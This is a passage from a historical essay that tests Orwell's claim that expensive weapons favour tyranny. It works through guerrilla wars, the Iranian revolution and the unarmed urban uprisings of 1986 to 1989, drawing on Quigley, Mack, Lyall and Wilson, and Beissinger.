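| To specialist, 1917 | To authoritarian, 1934 | 17 years |

Quigley expected political changes to lag behind changes in weapons, and thought the lag had shortened as communications improved. But if the lag can be anything from 17 to 500 years, it is fairly easy to find an earlier change in weapons to match a political change. Five changes are also too few to establish a pattern, especially when the same person chose the dates for both the weapons and the politics.

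Unlike Orwell, Quigley took soldiers into account by listing morale as one of the five elements of force, along with weapons, organisation, communications and transport. He acknowledged that his chronology paid more attention to weapons than to organisation or morale, so it cannot be used to judge how much weapons mattered compared with the other two.

Quigley thought the trend could end. In a 1961 passage, quoted in a chapter defending private gun ownership (Independent Institute, 1983), he hoped for new weapons and tactics so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile. He thought this could revive democracy. Orwell had allowed for the same possibility in 1945. Cheap drones used by rebels are an obvious recent candidate for such a weapon.

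### Whether the examples fit

The longbow is Orwell's weakest example. A contemporary observer quoted in the Independent Institute's chapter reported that some rebels in the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381 carried only sticks, rusty swords or axes. Others had bows discoloured by age and smoke, and many of their arrows had a single feather. The revolt failed. According to the same chapter, most peasants in China could not afford a bow. Meanwhile, English kings were using longbowmen to win battles in France, so a simple weapon could also serve a monarchy well.

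The musket fits Orwell's argument better, but not as neatly as he suggested. European armies adopted the flintlock in the decades around 1700, yet absolute monarchs ruled much of the continent for most of the following century. Quigley thought guns remained expensive and hard to use for over four hundred years after their introduction, until a cheap, convenient one arrived in the nineteenth century. He and Orwell agreed that ordinary people's guns mattered in the American and French revolutions. But distance from Britain and, later, an alliance with France also helped the Americans, so the musket may have been necessary for their victory without being the main reason for it.

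Orwell's best evidence is the rifle. The Ethiopians defeated an Italian army in 1896, when both sides relied mainly on rifles and artillery, and lost to Italy in 1936, when the Italians had bombers, tanks and poison gas. This fits his rule that a simple weapon helps the weak only while the strong have no answer to it. His other cases are mixed, since the Boers lost in 1902 and the Moroccans of the Rif in 1926. In all of these wars people were fighting a foreign power, so the wars provide little evidence about whether citizens with rifles could overthrow their own government.

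### Democracy after 1945

If costly weapons favour despotism, democracy should have suffered in the decades after 1945, when jet aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons cost far more than anything Orwell had seen. Quigley dated an authoritarian age from 1934 to his own time.

Democracy spread after 1945, largely contrary to Orwell's argument. West Germany, Italy and Japan became lasting democracies after the war, and India did so after independence. Greece, Portugal and Spain replaced dictatorships with elected governments in the 1970s, as did much of Latin America in the 1980s and much of eastern Europe after 1989. Democracy has lost ground since the mid-2000s, but the world still has far more democracies than in 1945. Three of the first four countries to build atomic bombs, the United States, Britain and France, were democracies and remained so.

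Orwell's rule could still hold as a tendency. Democracy may have spread for unrelated reasons, such as the outcome of the Second World War, and might have spread further if weapons had stayed cheap. But the rule has little value for prediction if other causes can outweigh it for half a century or more.

Orwell gave part of a better explanation in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (May 1946), where he criticised Burnham for ignoring the military advantages of democracies. He argued that where ordinary people can get a hearing, governments are less likely to make enormous mistakes, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated. The price of a weapon helps determine which states can have it, but does not make those states tyrannies. A rich democracy can also afford tanks and bombers, and in 1945 the United States had just used them to help destroy two dictatorships.

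In the same essay Orwell called the habit of assuming that present trends will continue "a major mental disease". He predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, and that a huge slave empire would not endure even if someone established it. This is hard to reconcile with what he had written seven months earlier about an age as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. He still believed that the world had been drifting towards oligarchy for fifty years, but he no longer treated the drift as irreversible. By 1947, however, he again thought that a world of unchanging, totalitarian super-states was the most likely future.

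Orwell was right about several other things. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, two superpowers dominated world politics for the next four decades, and neither used nuclear weapons against the other. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that he did not consider what happens when one of the super-states collapses. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

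### The bomb and the crowd

Those warheads could not have held the Soviet Union together, because a nuclear weapon is almost useless against a revolt at home. If a million people filled the centre of a capital to demand that the ruler resign, a bomb large enough to kill them would also destroy the ministries, the barracks and the homes of the ruler's own supporters. Some of the surviving soldiers would have lost relatives. The protesters would know this, so they would not believe a threat to use the bomb.

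Quigley's distinction between weapons that destroy and weapons that compel helps to explain the problem. A policeman with a baton can vary the force of his blows and stop when the other person obeys. Someone with a hand grenade can kill a prisoner but cannot use it to put him into a vehicle if he flatly refuses. Quigley classed modern bombs and rockets as weapons that destroy. He also argued that the aim of a conflict between communities is to break the other side's organisation while leaving its people and property largely intact. A ruler has even more reason to want this at home, because he needs those people to pay taxes and run the railways.

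South Africa's government built six nuclear bombs, most of them during the 1980s, when it was facing mass unrest in the black townships. It put down the unrest with police and soldiers, and it dismantled the bombs before apartheid ended.

The objection has limits. A ruler might be less reluctant to bomb a remote province than his own capital, though no government has yet used a nuclear weapon against its own people. The bomb can also protect a government indirectly, by deterring other countries from helping the rebels. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956 with tanks and artillery, but Western governments stayed out partly because they feared a nuclear war.

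The objection also does not apply to Orwell's other tyrannical weapons. A government can send tanks into its own capital and use as much or as little force as it wants, provided the crews obey. The tank therefore supports Orwell's rule better than the atom bomb does, though some later statistical work suggests that heavily mechanised armies do worse against insurgents.

### Subject peoples and oppressed classes

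Uprisings by crowds in a capital may be an unfair test of Orwell's argument, because he was writing mainly about power between states. Most of the essay concerns which countries can build the bomb and how they will treat one another, and the peoples he names as users of the rifle were resisting foreign armies or empires. *George Orwell on Political Realism and the Future of Europe* supports this reading, presenting him as a political realist who assumed violence was endemic to social life and wanted a united Europe as a means of survival in a world struggle.

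This defence answers much of the objection about the crowd, since a great power could in principle bomb a distant colony without destroying itself. But it does not cover Orwell's claims about revolt at home. He said that the outlook was more hopeless for "subject peoples and oppressed classes", that modern weapons favoured the state against the individual, and that the musket had made popular insurrection a more serious business than it could be in his own day.

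The forecast was poor even for subject peoples. Britain left India in 1947 without fighting. Orwell noted in his essay on Gandhi that very few observers would have predicted this until about a year before it happened. He gave some of the credit to the Labour government and thought that one headed by Churchill would have acted differently. Britain did not yet have the bomb when it left India, but France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, while its army was fighting Algerian rebels. Algeria became independent two years later.

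## Guerrilla victories and the fall of the Shah, 1949 to 1979

The Algerian rebels fighting France in 1960 had no tanks or aircraft and little prospect of winning a battle. They relied on guerrilla war, the method behind most of the armed revolutions that succeeded in the thirty years after 1945. Engels had argued that insurgents who waited behind barricades for a modern army would lose to it. His argument did not rule out guerrilla war, because guerrillas did not intend to hold fixed positions against the army.

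### Fighting where the army was weak

A government could use its garrison, artillery and trains against an uprising in a few city streets, but guerrillas went where soldiers were few and roads were bad, attacked small posts and left before help came. Hobsbawm, writing in New Left Review during the Vietnam War, listed their military resources as simple weapons, close knowledge of difficult country, mobility, endurance and a refusal to fight a concentrated force face to face. He pointed out that bandits had always fought this way and that guerrillas, like bandits, were helpless without the support of local people, who hid them and told them where the soldiers were.

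He thought the new element was the politics. Guerrillas could now find mass support in widely separated parts of a country by appealing to the poor against the rich or to everyone against a foreign occupier. They lost where their appeal was too narrow. In Malaya they came almost entirely from the Chinese minority and in Kenya from the Kikuyu, and most other people in both colonies stayed out of the movement.

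Guerrilla war also eased a problem Engels had noted in 1895, that insurgents could no longer make their own cartridges. Hobsbawm wrote that guerrillas captured, bought or stole much of their equipment from the other side. They could do this a few rifles at a time from isolated patrols, whereas the workers of Berlin would have had to seize an arsenal.

The political scientist Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, drew on Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communists, and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap to describe how an army fighting guerrillas runs short of soldiers. If the army spreads out to control territory, each detachment is weak enough to attack, but if it concentrates, it leaves other areas unguarded. It can escape this problem only by adding a great many soldiers, which costs money and reduces political support.

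The Chinese Communists adopted this kind of war after failing in the cities. In 1927 the Nationalists destroyed the party's organisation in Shanghai, and an uprising in Canton that December lasted three days. The party rebuilt itself in the countryside and expanded there during the war with Japan. Rice, who had served in China as an American diplomat, writes in *Wars of the Third Kind* (1990) that when full civil war resumed in 1946, the Nationalists had roughly five times as many combat troops and rifles, nearly all the heavy equipment and transport, and an unopposed air force. In December 1946 the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, told the American envoy that he could exterminate the Communist forces within months, but less than three years later they held the whole mainland.

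The Communists used ambushes, but by late 1948 they were also fighting battles that involved hundreds of thousands of men, with artillery they had captured. Nationalist units were surrendering or changing sides in large numbers, and in January 1949 the general defending Peking handed over the city and its garrison of about 200,000. China therefore fits the conditional rule that no revolution succeeds against an intact army, and the evidence that the army was no longer intact dates from well before the war ended. It fits less well with Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour the state, because the Communists gained the Nationalists' expensive weapons when Nationalist soldiers surrendered or changed sides.

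### Cuba, 1956 to 1959

Cuba is harder to reconcile with the conditional rule. Russell classed it as a successful rebellion, although she found that defections from the army were few and late.

Fulgencio Batista took power in Cuba in a 1952 coup. Fidel Castro landed in the east of the island in December 1956 with about eighty men, and the army scattered them within days. About twenty regrouped in the forested mountains of the Sierra Maestra. *Cuban Revolution*, a reference article, lists 20,000 government troops and 3,000 rebels in 1958, though Castro had only a few hundred men for much of that year.

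Batista's forces won easily in the towns, as Engels would have predicted. Students attacked the presidential palace in Havana in March 1957 and failed. In September, sailors mutinied in the port of Cienfuegos, and the government crushed them with bombers and tanks, according to HistoryNet. The sailors were trained and had military weapons, but they were holding a fixed position against forces that obeyed orders.

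The rebels had more success in the mountains. In May 1957, 127 of them attacked a garrison of 140 at El Uvero, on the coast, and forced it to surrender. A year later Batista launched his one major offensive against the Sierra Maestra. Many accounts say he sent 12,000 soldiers against about 300 rebels. *May 24, 1958* (2009), a blog post on the campaign, puts the force at only six battalions with air and naval support, about a quarter of Batista's troops, which would be about 5,000 men if he had 20,000 in all. Even then, the army would have outnumbered the rebels by more than fifteen to one.

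Soldiers climbing into the hills ran into ambushes and minefields. In July a battalion landed from the sea to surprise Castro's base, but the rebels surrounded it and more than 400 soldiers surrendered. Its commander, Major José Quevedo, later joined the rebels. The army did better at Las Mercedes at the end of the month, where it trapped Castro's men and killed perhaps 70 of them. Castro proposed a ceasefire, General Eulogio Cantillo accepted, and the rebels slipped back into the mountains during it. By early August the army had lost 207 dead and 433 captured, and the number captured was larger than the rebel force at the start. Batista's aircraft, which had easily found the mutineers in Cienfuegos, had much more trouble finding small groups under trees.

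Castro then sent columns west. In the last days of December, a few hundred men under Ernesto "Che" Guevara attacked Santa Clara, in the middle of the island. The army used fighters, bombers, guns and tanks against them, according to an account in the Macau Daily Times, but the rebels derailed an armoured train carrying soldiers and weapons, and the soldiers gave up. Cantillo was already negotiating with Castro. Batista fled at about three in the morning on 1 January 1959, and the garrisons in Havana surrendered without a battle. *Cuban Revolution* gives the death toll for the whole war as 2,000 on the government's side and 1,000 on the rebels'.

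Batista never used his full army, though all of it was on one island and obeyed him for most of the war, so Cuba is not a clear exception to the strict rule. *May 24, 1958* explains that he wanted most of his troops to keep guarding sugar mills and fields of sugar and coffee, which the rebels were attacking more and more often.

A defender of the rule can therefore say that Batista could not use his army, just as Britain could not use all of its army in America. But Castro's men created Batista's difficulty themselves by raiding the mills, whereas Britain had to fight across the Atlantic whatever the American rebels did. If guerrillas can tie down three-quarters of a loyal army, a government is safe under the rule only until they have had time to do so.

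There is also reason to doubt this army's loyalty by the summer of 1958. Few soldiers deserted to the rebels, but most of a battalion surrendered, and a general let a trapped enemy negotiate his way out. Over two years the soldiers seem to have gradually lost the will to fight, mostly without openly refusing to. Cuba is not quite an exception to the strict rule, but it plainly refutes the idea that tanks and bombers had made armed rebellion hopeless.

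### Algeria and colonial wars

In Algeria the French army stayed more willing to fight than the French government. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that the only negotiation was war. France eventually sent 400,000 men. In 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers, who used torture widely, destroyed the FLN's network in the city of Algiers. The FLN never regained the military initiative, as Mack points out, yet France gave up within a few years. By 1962 President Charles de Gaulle had granted all the rebels' original demands, and French voters overwhelmingly approved. Historians generally put the Algerian dead in the hundreds of thousands, and the Algerian government has long claimed 1.5 million.

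French soldiers did refuse orders in the Algerian War, but their refusal helped the government. In April 1961, four retired generals who wanted to keep Algeria French seized Algiers. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops. Many conscripts heard it on their transistor radios and refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

Algeria seems to refute the conditional rule, if the rule covers colonial wars. The French army was large, well armed, mostly obedient and a short sea crossing from home. A defender of the rule could reply that France was no longer willing to use the army in full. But then any government that gives up would count as lacking an intact army, and the rule would mean only that governments lose when they stop fighting.

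The rule should exclude colonial wars because a colonial power can go home, a difference anyone can point out before a war begins. De Gaulle withdrew from Algeria and governed France for another seven years, while Batista could only go into exile. Excluding these wars also means that people who believe the rule can no longer cite Britain's victories in Malaya and Kenya as support.

### Why stronger powers gave up

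Mack asked how rebels could win a war without a military victory. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After 1946 it could not hold the territory with nearly 200,000 men and much better weapons. The United States later sent 500,000 troops and also had to leave.

His explanation starts from the fact that the rebels could not invade France or America. The war was total for the rebels, because a foreign army was occupying their country, but limited for the stronger power, because losing would not threaten its survival. The stronger power's government therefore could not mobilise fully, and at first saw no need to. At their peak, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25 per cent of the American population.

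As a limited war drags on, it takes money the government could spend elsewhere. Conscripts' families ask what the sacrifice is for, and people who would accept brutal methods in a war of survival begin to object to them. The quarrel over the war then adds to its burden. The rebels need only avoid destruction and keep that burden growing. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese defeated just 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina, but the French government lost the political ability to continue the war.

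Unequal stakes affected soldiers too. Mack mentions that American troops mutinied, deserted and murdered over-zealous officers in the last years in Vietnam. Some senior officers wanted to withdraw before morale collapsed completely. The troops doubted that the war was worth dying for, whereas the soldiers in Petrograd in 1917 had been facing their own neighbours.

But unequal stakes do not guarantee a guerrilla victory. They were just as unequal in Malaya and Kenya, where the guerrillas lost. Mack also accepted that a foreign power would hold on harder where it had more to lose, as the Soviet Union did when it crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. His forecasts had mixed success. He had described the Portuguese elite as divided over its African wars, and in April 1974, after he had finished the main text, officers overthrew the government in Lisbon and Portugal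 soon left Africa. He also thought British withdrawal from Northern Ireland increasingly likely, but Britain stayed.

Mack excluded civil wars in which both sides are fighting for survival, and wars against settler regimes such as Rhodesia's, because those governments have almost no reason to hold back. This is the theory's most important limit for the argument about revolution, since a dictator facing revolt at home is usually in the same position. The theory explains Algeria and Vietnam, but it predicts that domestic rulers will be harder to wear down.

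### Armoured vehicles and information

Mack thought there were too few such wars for statistical tests. Lyall and Wilson later assembled a larger sample in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) by including every kind of government that had fought guerrillas. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla warfare and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. Before the First World War, the great powers defeated 81 per cent of the insurgencies they faced, and other states 80 per cent. Afterwards the figures fell to 40 and 33 per cent. In the remaining cases the government either lost or had to make concessions.

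Lyall and Wilson attributed much of the decline to mechanisation. For 167 wars since 1918, they divided the number of government soldiers by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles the government owned the year before the war. They sorted the armies into four groups, from those with more than 834 soldiers per vehicle to those with between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group lowered the estimated probability of a government victory by 50 per cent, with a wide uncertainty range of 7 to 89 per cent. This estimate controlled for factors including regime type, terrain, foreign help for the rebels and whether the government was an occupier. In wars since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 out of 32, compared with 41 out of 103 for the rest.

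The proposed explanation is that mechanised troops learn less from the population. A nineteenth-century army took its food and fodder from the people around it, often by force, so its soldiers dealt with them constantly and learned who they were. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from far away, lives on large bases and needs many of its men to drive and repair vehicles. It therefore has trouble telling guerrillas from everyone else and punishes the wrong people, some of whom join the rebels for protection.

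Lyall and Wilson looked for this mechanism in two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68 soldiers. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and gathered more information. A task force of 35,000 that included the 4th averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. But the 4th also had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region. Much of the evidence came from interviews with 25 soldiers and marines and from the experience of one of the two researchers, a former divisional chief of plans in Iraq. Lyall and Wilson called the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

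Later researchers have questioned both the cause and the mechanism. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on army structure or rebel motivation and looks to colonialism for the origins of the decline. This seriously challenges the long-run comparison, since many nineteenth-century victories were colonial and empires disappeared in the same decades in which armies bought tanks. It is less damaging to the finding that, within the same decade, more mechanised armies did worse than others.

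The theory implies that mechanised troops should kill more civilians because they cannot identify guerrillas. Mehrl (2023) tested this in *Rage and the Machines?* using conflicts from 1989 to 2016. He found no relationship between mechanisation and how many civilians governments deliberately killed, but rebels killed more civilians when they faced mechanised forces. He thinks armoured vehicles may make an army worse informed but better at fighting, and that the effects of these two changes on how it treats civilians could cancel out.

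The American infantry officer Van Wie, who studied Iraq with Jacob Walden, argues that how commanders used their troops mattered more than how many vehicles they had. In Ramadi in 2006, an armoured brigade faced nearly 100 attacks a day. It used its tanks to clear the city, then set up 12 outposts and sent more men out on foot, and violence fell steadily over nine months. The case fits the information theory quite well, since the brigade improved by getting out of its vehicles. It also suggests that an army can correct the problem without giving up its machines.

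Orwell called tanks inherently tyrannical, but heavily armoured states have often failed to subdue the countryside. Even if Lyall and Wilson are right, their result applies only to guerrilla war, because soldiers need local informants to find guerrillas but not to find a million people in the streets of a capital.

### Iran, 1978 to 1979

By 1977 Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had beaten the small guerrilla groups that began attacking his security forces in 1971. His government had killed several hundred of their members and broken most of their networks. His armed forces had about 400,000 men, more than 1,500 tanks and some of the most advanced American fighter aircraft, and between 1972 and 1976 he ordered about $10 billion worth of American arms. His army had not lost a war, he had oil revenue to pay it, and the United States supported him. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, who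 had linked earlier revolutions to military defeat and foreign pressure, acknowledged in 1982 that his fall did not fit that pattern.

The protests began in January 1978 in the religious city of Qom, after a newspaper insulted Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric in exile. Police killed several demonstrators. Shia Muslims hold a ceremony forty days after a death, so each round of killing led to new gatherings, and often to more deaths. By early September, crowds in Tehran numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

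The government declared martial law in Tehran and eleven other cities early on 8 September. Many of the people who gathered in Jaleh Square that morning had not heard the news. Soldiers ordered them to leave and then fired into the crowd. The opposition said thousands had died, while the government admitted to fewer than 100. The Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi later went through the files of the foundation that supports the families of the revolution's dead and counted 64 killed in the square and 24 elsewhere in the city. What people believed at the time affected later events more than the actual number did. The troops had also obeyed their orders, which was evidence that the Shah's army would fire on unarmed crowds.

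The opposition responded with strikes, which were much harder to suppress by gunfire. Oil workers began walking out in September, and by early November production had fallen from more than five million barrels a day to between one and two million. The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November and sent troops into the oilfields. Soldiers could occupy a refinery and arrest the strike's leaders, but they could not run the industry. Many workers went back under threat and walked out again in December. By the end of the year Iran was exporting no oil and its people were queuing for heating fuel. Strikes also shut banks, customs posts, newspapers and much of the civil service. The state depended on oil, and its oil workers showed, as Russian railwaymen had in February 1917, that a government's technology works only if its operators cooperate.

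Khomeini told his followers not to attack soldiers and called on the soldiers to desert. Demonstrators put flowers in rifle barrels and shouted that the troops were their brothers. This was close to the moral effect on troops that Engels had attributed to the barricade. But the results were slow to appear, and troops went on killing people in many cities that winter. On 10 and 11 December, during the holiest days of the Shia calendar, millions marched across the country while the army in Tehran largely kept out of their way. On the 11th, soldiers of the Imperial Guard, the Shah's most trusted force, opened fire in their officers' mess at a Tehran barracks and killed at least a dozen people.

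By the generals' own estimate, desertions rose from perhaps one or two hundred a day in the autumn to about a thousand a day by the last weeks. A thousand a day for a month would have been only 30,000 men out of 400,000. Most of the army was still in its barracks, but its commanders no longer knew whether conscripts would obey an order to fire on a very large crowd.

The Shah, who was secretly ill with cancer, repeatedly told his commanders to avoid mass bloodshed. He later wrote that a sovereign could not save his throne by shedding his countrymen's blood. He left Iran on 16 January 1979. For years he had dealt with each senior commander separately so that they could not plot against him, and without him they struggled to act together. Khomeini returned on 1 February to an enormous welcome and named his own prime minister, although Shapour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last appointee, still held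 the office.

A mutiny brought down the government. On the night of 9 February, air force technicians at a base in eastern Tehran clashed with the Imperial Guard. Civilians, including the remaining guerrillas, came to help the technicians, who opened the armoury. On 10 February the government extended the curfew, and Khomeini told people to ignore it. Crowds built barricades and captured police stations and arms depots. On the morning of 11 February the senior commanders met, declared the armed forces neutral to prevent further bloodshed, and ordered the troops back to barracks. Bakhtiar's government fell that day.

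The Shah's fall disproves the absolute claim. He had weapons that neither Engels nor Orwell had seen, and he lost to a movement that was almost entirely unarmed until its last three days. The conditional rule still holds. The shooting in the officers' mess, the desertions and the technicians' revolt all came before the army declared itself neutral, so the evidence of its weakness doesn't depend on the government's fall. But the effects of the Shah's restraint are difficult to separate from those of the soldiers' reluctance. Some of his officers, and some American officials, thought that a harsher ruler could have won in the autumn, while the troops were still obeying. Others thought that harsher orders would only have broken the army sooner. No one can settle the question, because he never gave such orders on a national scale.

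The revolution also killed far fewer people than the 60,000 or more claimed in the preamble to the Islamic Republic's constitution. Baghi counted 2,781 deaths in 1978 and 1979, now the figure historians cite most often. That is slightly fewer than the 3,000 insurgents killed in four days in Paris in June 1848, according to Ohio University's account. In May 1979 Khomeini ordered the creation of the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force loyal to the new order, instead of relying on the army, which had declared itself neutral. The Guards have also helped to suppress the protests since 2025.

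## Crowds and rebels against modern states, 1986 to 2026

Seven years after the Shah fell, a revolution in the Philippines overthrew President Ferdinand Marcos in four days. In February 1986 Marcos claimed victory in an election he had plainly rigged. He then discovered that officers close to his defence minister were plotting a coup. The minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces shut themselves up in two military camps in Manila, and the Catholic archbishop asked people over the radio to protect them. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the avenue outside. The tanks Marcos sent stopped in front of the crowd, more and more units changed sides, and Marcos fled.

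Gathering a large unarmed crowd in the capital has since become the most common way to attempt a revolution. The American political scientist Mark Beissinger has explained this change most fully, starting with the weapons that worried Engels.

### Why revolution left the city and returned

The central idea of Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) is the "proximity dilemma". A government's nerve centres are in its cities, above all in the capital. Rebels can disrupt the government most when they are close to these centres, but they are then also within reach of most of its troops. Farther away, they are safer but disrupt very little.

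In the nineteenth century most revolutionaries accepted the danger and rose in the capital with guns. Beissinger told Laczó (2022), in *Mark R. Beissinger*, that such risings rarely succeeded as the state's firepower increased. On the podcast Democracy Paradox he put the success rate of armed urban revolts at about one in five. From the 1920s revolutionaries moved to the countryside, where they were safer and had more time but could not disrupt the government directly. Rural movements could survive even serious blunders, such as Castro's landing in Cuba.

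Beissinger cites Engels on firepower and considers firepower the main reason for the move. His figures support Engels on the result but are weaker evidence about the cause. They start in 1900, when armies already had magazine rifles, so they can't show how rebels fared before those weapons. Insurgents in Paris had usually lost before 1848 too. Armed rebels may also have faced the most violent governments. In Jacobin's *What Does Revolution Mean in the 21st Century?* (2023), Beissinger told Chris Maisano that governments in the early twentieth century shot at unarmed crowds or rode them down so often that revolutionaries had to arm themselves just for protection.

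The unarmed share of revolutionary episodes in cities has risen from a quarter before 1985 to three-quarters since. Beissinger thinks the main reason is that cities have grown. By his count, which varies slightly between interviews, the number of cities with a million people rose from around ten in 1900 to more than 500. The average share of a country's population living in its capital rose from 7 to 19 per cent. Loudspeakers, television and later the internet made it possible to assemble and address a huge crowd, whereas before the 1930s people more than about ten metres from a speaker could not hear. Boulevards and squares gave crowds room to gather. Beissinger accepts the usual account, which Traugott doubts, that Haussmann rebuilt Paris partly to prevent barricades. If so, governments that copied Haussmann prevented revolts fought from barricades but made revolts by large unarmed crowds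 easier.

Weapons also changed in a way that neither Engels nor Orwell had considered, as police acquired tear gas, water cannon and other means of breaking up a crowd without shooting at it. Unarmed revolutionary crowds were six times as likely to suffer deaths in the early twentieth century as they are today. Beissinger argues that these newer weapons made unarmed revolution less dangerous and so helped it spread.

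Beissinger's book *The Revolutionary City* draws on 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014, according to Thomson's (2023) review of the same title. Beissinger defines an episode as a mass siege of a government by its own population that aims to change the regime, so the data include failed attempts. Revolutions succeeded about once every two years in the early twentieth century and about twice a year by the early twenty-first. Attempts also became more common, but by much less. In an earlier count by Beissinger, quoted by Grinin and Grinin, new episodes rose from 2.44 a year in 1900–1949 to 4.10 a year in 1985–2014.

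Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 20 per cent in the early period and nearly 50 per cent in the later one. These rates are rough because the periods do not match exactly. But the odds clearly improved over a century in which armies gained machine guns, tanks and aircraft, the opposite of what believers in the absolute claim would expect.

### How a crowd wins

A crowd that cannot defeat the army can still make it harder for a government to stay in power. People in the square have relatives, friends and colleagues in the ministries and the police, and a larger crowd has more of these ties. Shops, banks and offices close. A massacre in the middle of the capital may also drive people who had stayed at home into the streets, near the buildings the government most needs to hold. Governments worry much less about provoking protest when they kill people in remote villages,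 where few outsiders see it.

Beissinger found that a crowd was more likely to win the closer it gathered to the chief executive's office, so location matters as well as size. A strike by 4 per cent of a population might still fail to dislodge the government. In the revolutions whose participants he studied, between 7 and 18 per cent of the population took part.

In *Location and Rebellion*, Beissinger tested the claim, made by many theories, that revolutions break out where the state is weak. He compared conditions in 165 countries the year before a revolutionary episode began. Rural revolts began in countries with fewer soldiers for their population, fewer roads and post offices, and less control over their territory. Urban revolts began in countries with average or above-average state capacity and more soldiers for their population than most. No measure of military or police strength predicted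 whether an urban revolt would break out, but openings such as a contested election or a revolution in another country did. Any one of these openings more than quadrupled the risk.

So a strong army does not by itself deter people in cities from rebelling. But this finding is only about how revolts begin, while the conditional rule is about how they end. Beissinger's view of how they end is close to Chorley's, since he thinks urban revolutions need defections from the regime. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, the opposition contacted people inside the security services before the crowds came out. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* likewise argues that most nonviolent campaigns face the question of what the military will do. In Georgia in 2003, protesters decided at the last minute to carry long-stemmed roses so that the soldiers guarding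 parliament could see they were unarmed.

City growth was only one reason crowds had a better chance of success after the Cold War. The United States supported many opposition movements. Many dictatorships also held elections that they then had to rig, which made them easier to topple.

Tarrow, in *What's New in Revolutions?*, admires the book but doubts that its categories are as distinct as Beissinger makes them. The Tunisian revolution of 2010 and 2011 began with economic demands in the interior and became an urban revolution only as it approached the capital. Russia's 1905 revolution, part of a tradition Beissinger treats as agrarian, began with a peaceful demonstration in St Petersburg. The objection affects how many revolutions belong to each type more than the proximity dilemma.

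### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

Two Communist governments faced enormous unarmed crowds in 1989, four months apart, and both had troops ready.

In Leipzig, East Germany, people had been marching on Mondays after prayers at the Nikolaikirche church. The party leader, Erich Honecker, told district officials on 8 October to prevent further disturbances. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen for the following evening. A militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The government had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing that June, so people in Leipzig had good reason to fear the same.

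About 70,000 people came, several times as many as the week before. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The conductor Kurt Masur, two other well-known citizens and three local party secretaries appealed for calm over loudspeakers across the centre. The acting district party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, said he would call back. He still had not called when the march approached the main station, and Hackenberg told the police to pull back and defend only themselves. By the time Krenz rang to agree, the crowd had walked most of the way round the city's ring road. Honecker lost office nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

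In Leipzig, it was mostly the people in charge who refused. Nobody with the authority to give an order to shoot was willing to take responsibility for it, so hardly anyone had such an order to disobey. We therefore don't know whether the men in the side streets would have fired. Their superiors also knew that the Soviet Union would not send any of its more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany to help.

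In Beijing, there was much more open refusal, but it failed. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square since the spring. On 18 May the army's regional command told Major General Xu Qinxian to bring the 38th Group Army into the city to enforce martial law, and he declined to lead it. Several retired senior officers signed a letter asking the leadership to keep the army out. When the first troops drove in on the night of 19 May, residents surrounded their trucks, brought them food and argued with them. After a few days the troops withdrew to the outskirts.

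The leadership then had almost two weeks to recover. It arrested Xu, who later served a prison sentence, and put another officer in charge of his army. It brought in perhaps 200,000 soldiers from many parts of the country and kept them in camps where they heard only the official account of the protests. On the evening of 3 June it ordered them to reach the square by early morning, whatever stood in their way. The 38th Group Army, which Xu had refused to lead against the protesters, led the advance from the west and began shooting people at the Muxidi crossing at about ten o'clock. Estimates of the number killed in the city range from the government's figure of about 300, which included soldiers, to several thousand.

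Some units still held back. The next morning, the 28th Group Army stopped among furious residents at Muxidi and abandoned dozens of vehicles, which the crowd burned. The commander of another division reportedly kept radio silence and led his men around the suburbs. An army report later that year is said to have listed 111 officers who had seriously broken discipline and about 1,400 soldiers who had thrown away their weapons and run. That would be less than 1 per cent of the force.

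These refusals did not spread, partly because other soldiers could not see them. A general who claimed that he could not find the road protected himself as well as the crowd, but other divisions could not tell that he was refusing. In Petrograd in 1917, the Volynsky men had gone straight to the neighbouring barracks and brought out the soldiers there within hours. The units in Beijing came from different armies, approached by different routes and had little contact with one another. Each commander could assume that the others would obey and that he would be punished alone if he did not. Xu had refused openly, but he did so more than two weeks before the shooting, which gave the leadership time to replace him.

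China's leadership was also more united than Honecker's. Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the party's military commission, had already pushed aside General Secretary Zhao Ziyang for opposing martial law. Soldiers in Beijing had clear orders from leaders who were prepared to take the blame.

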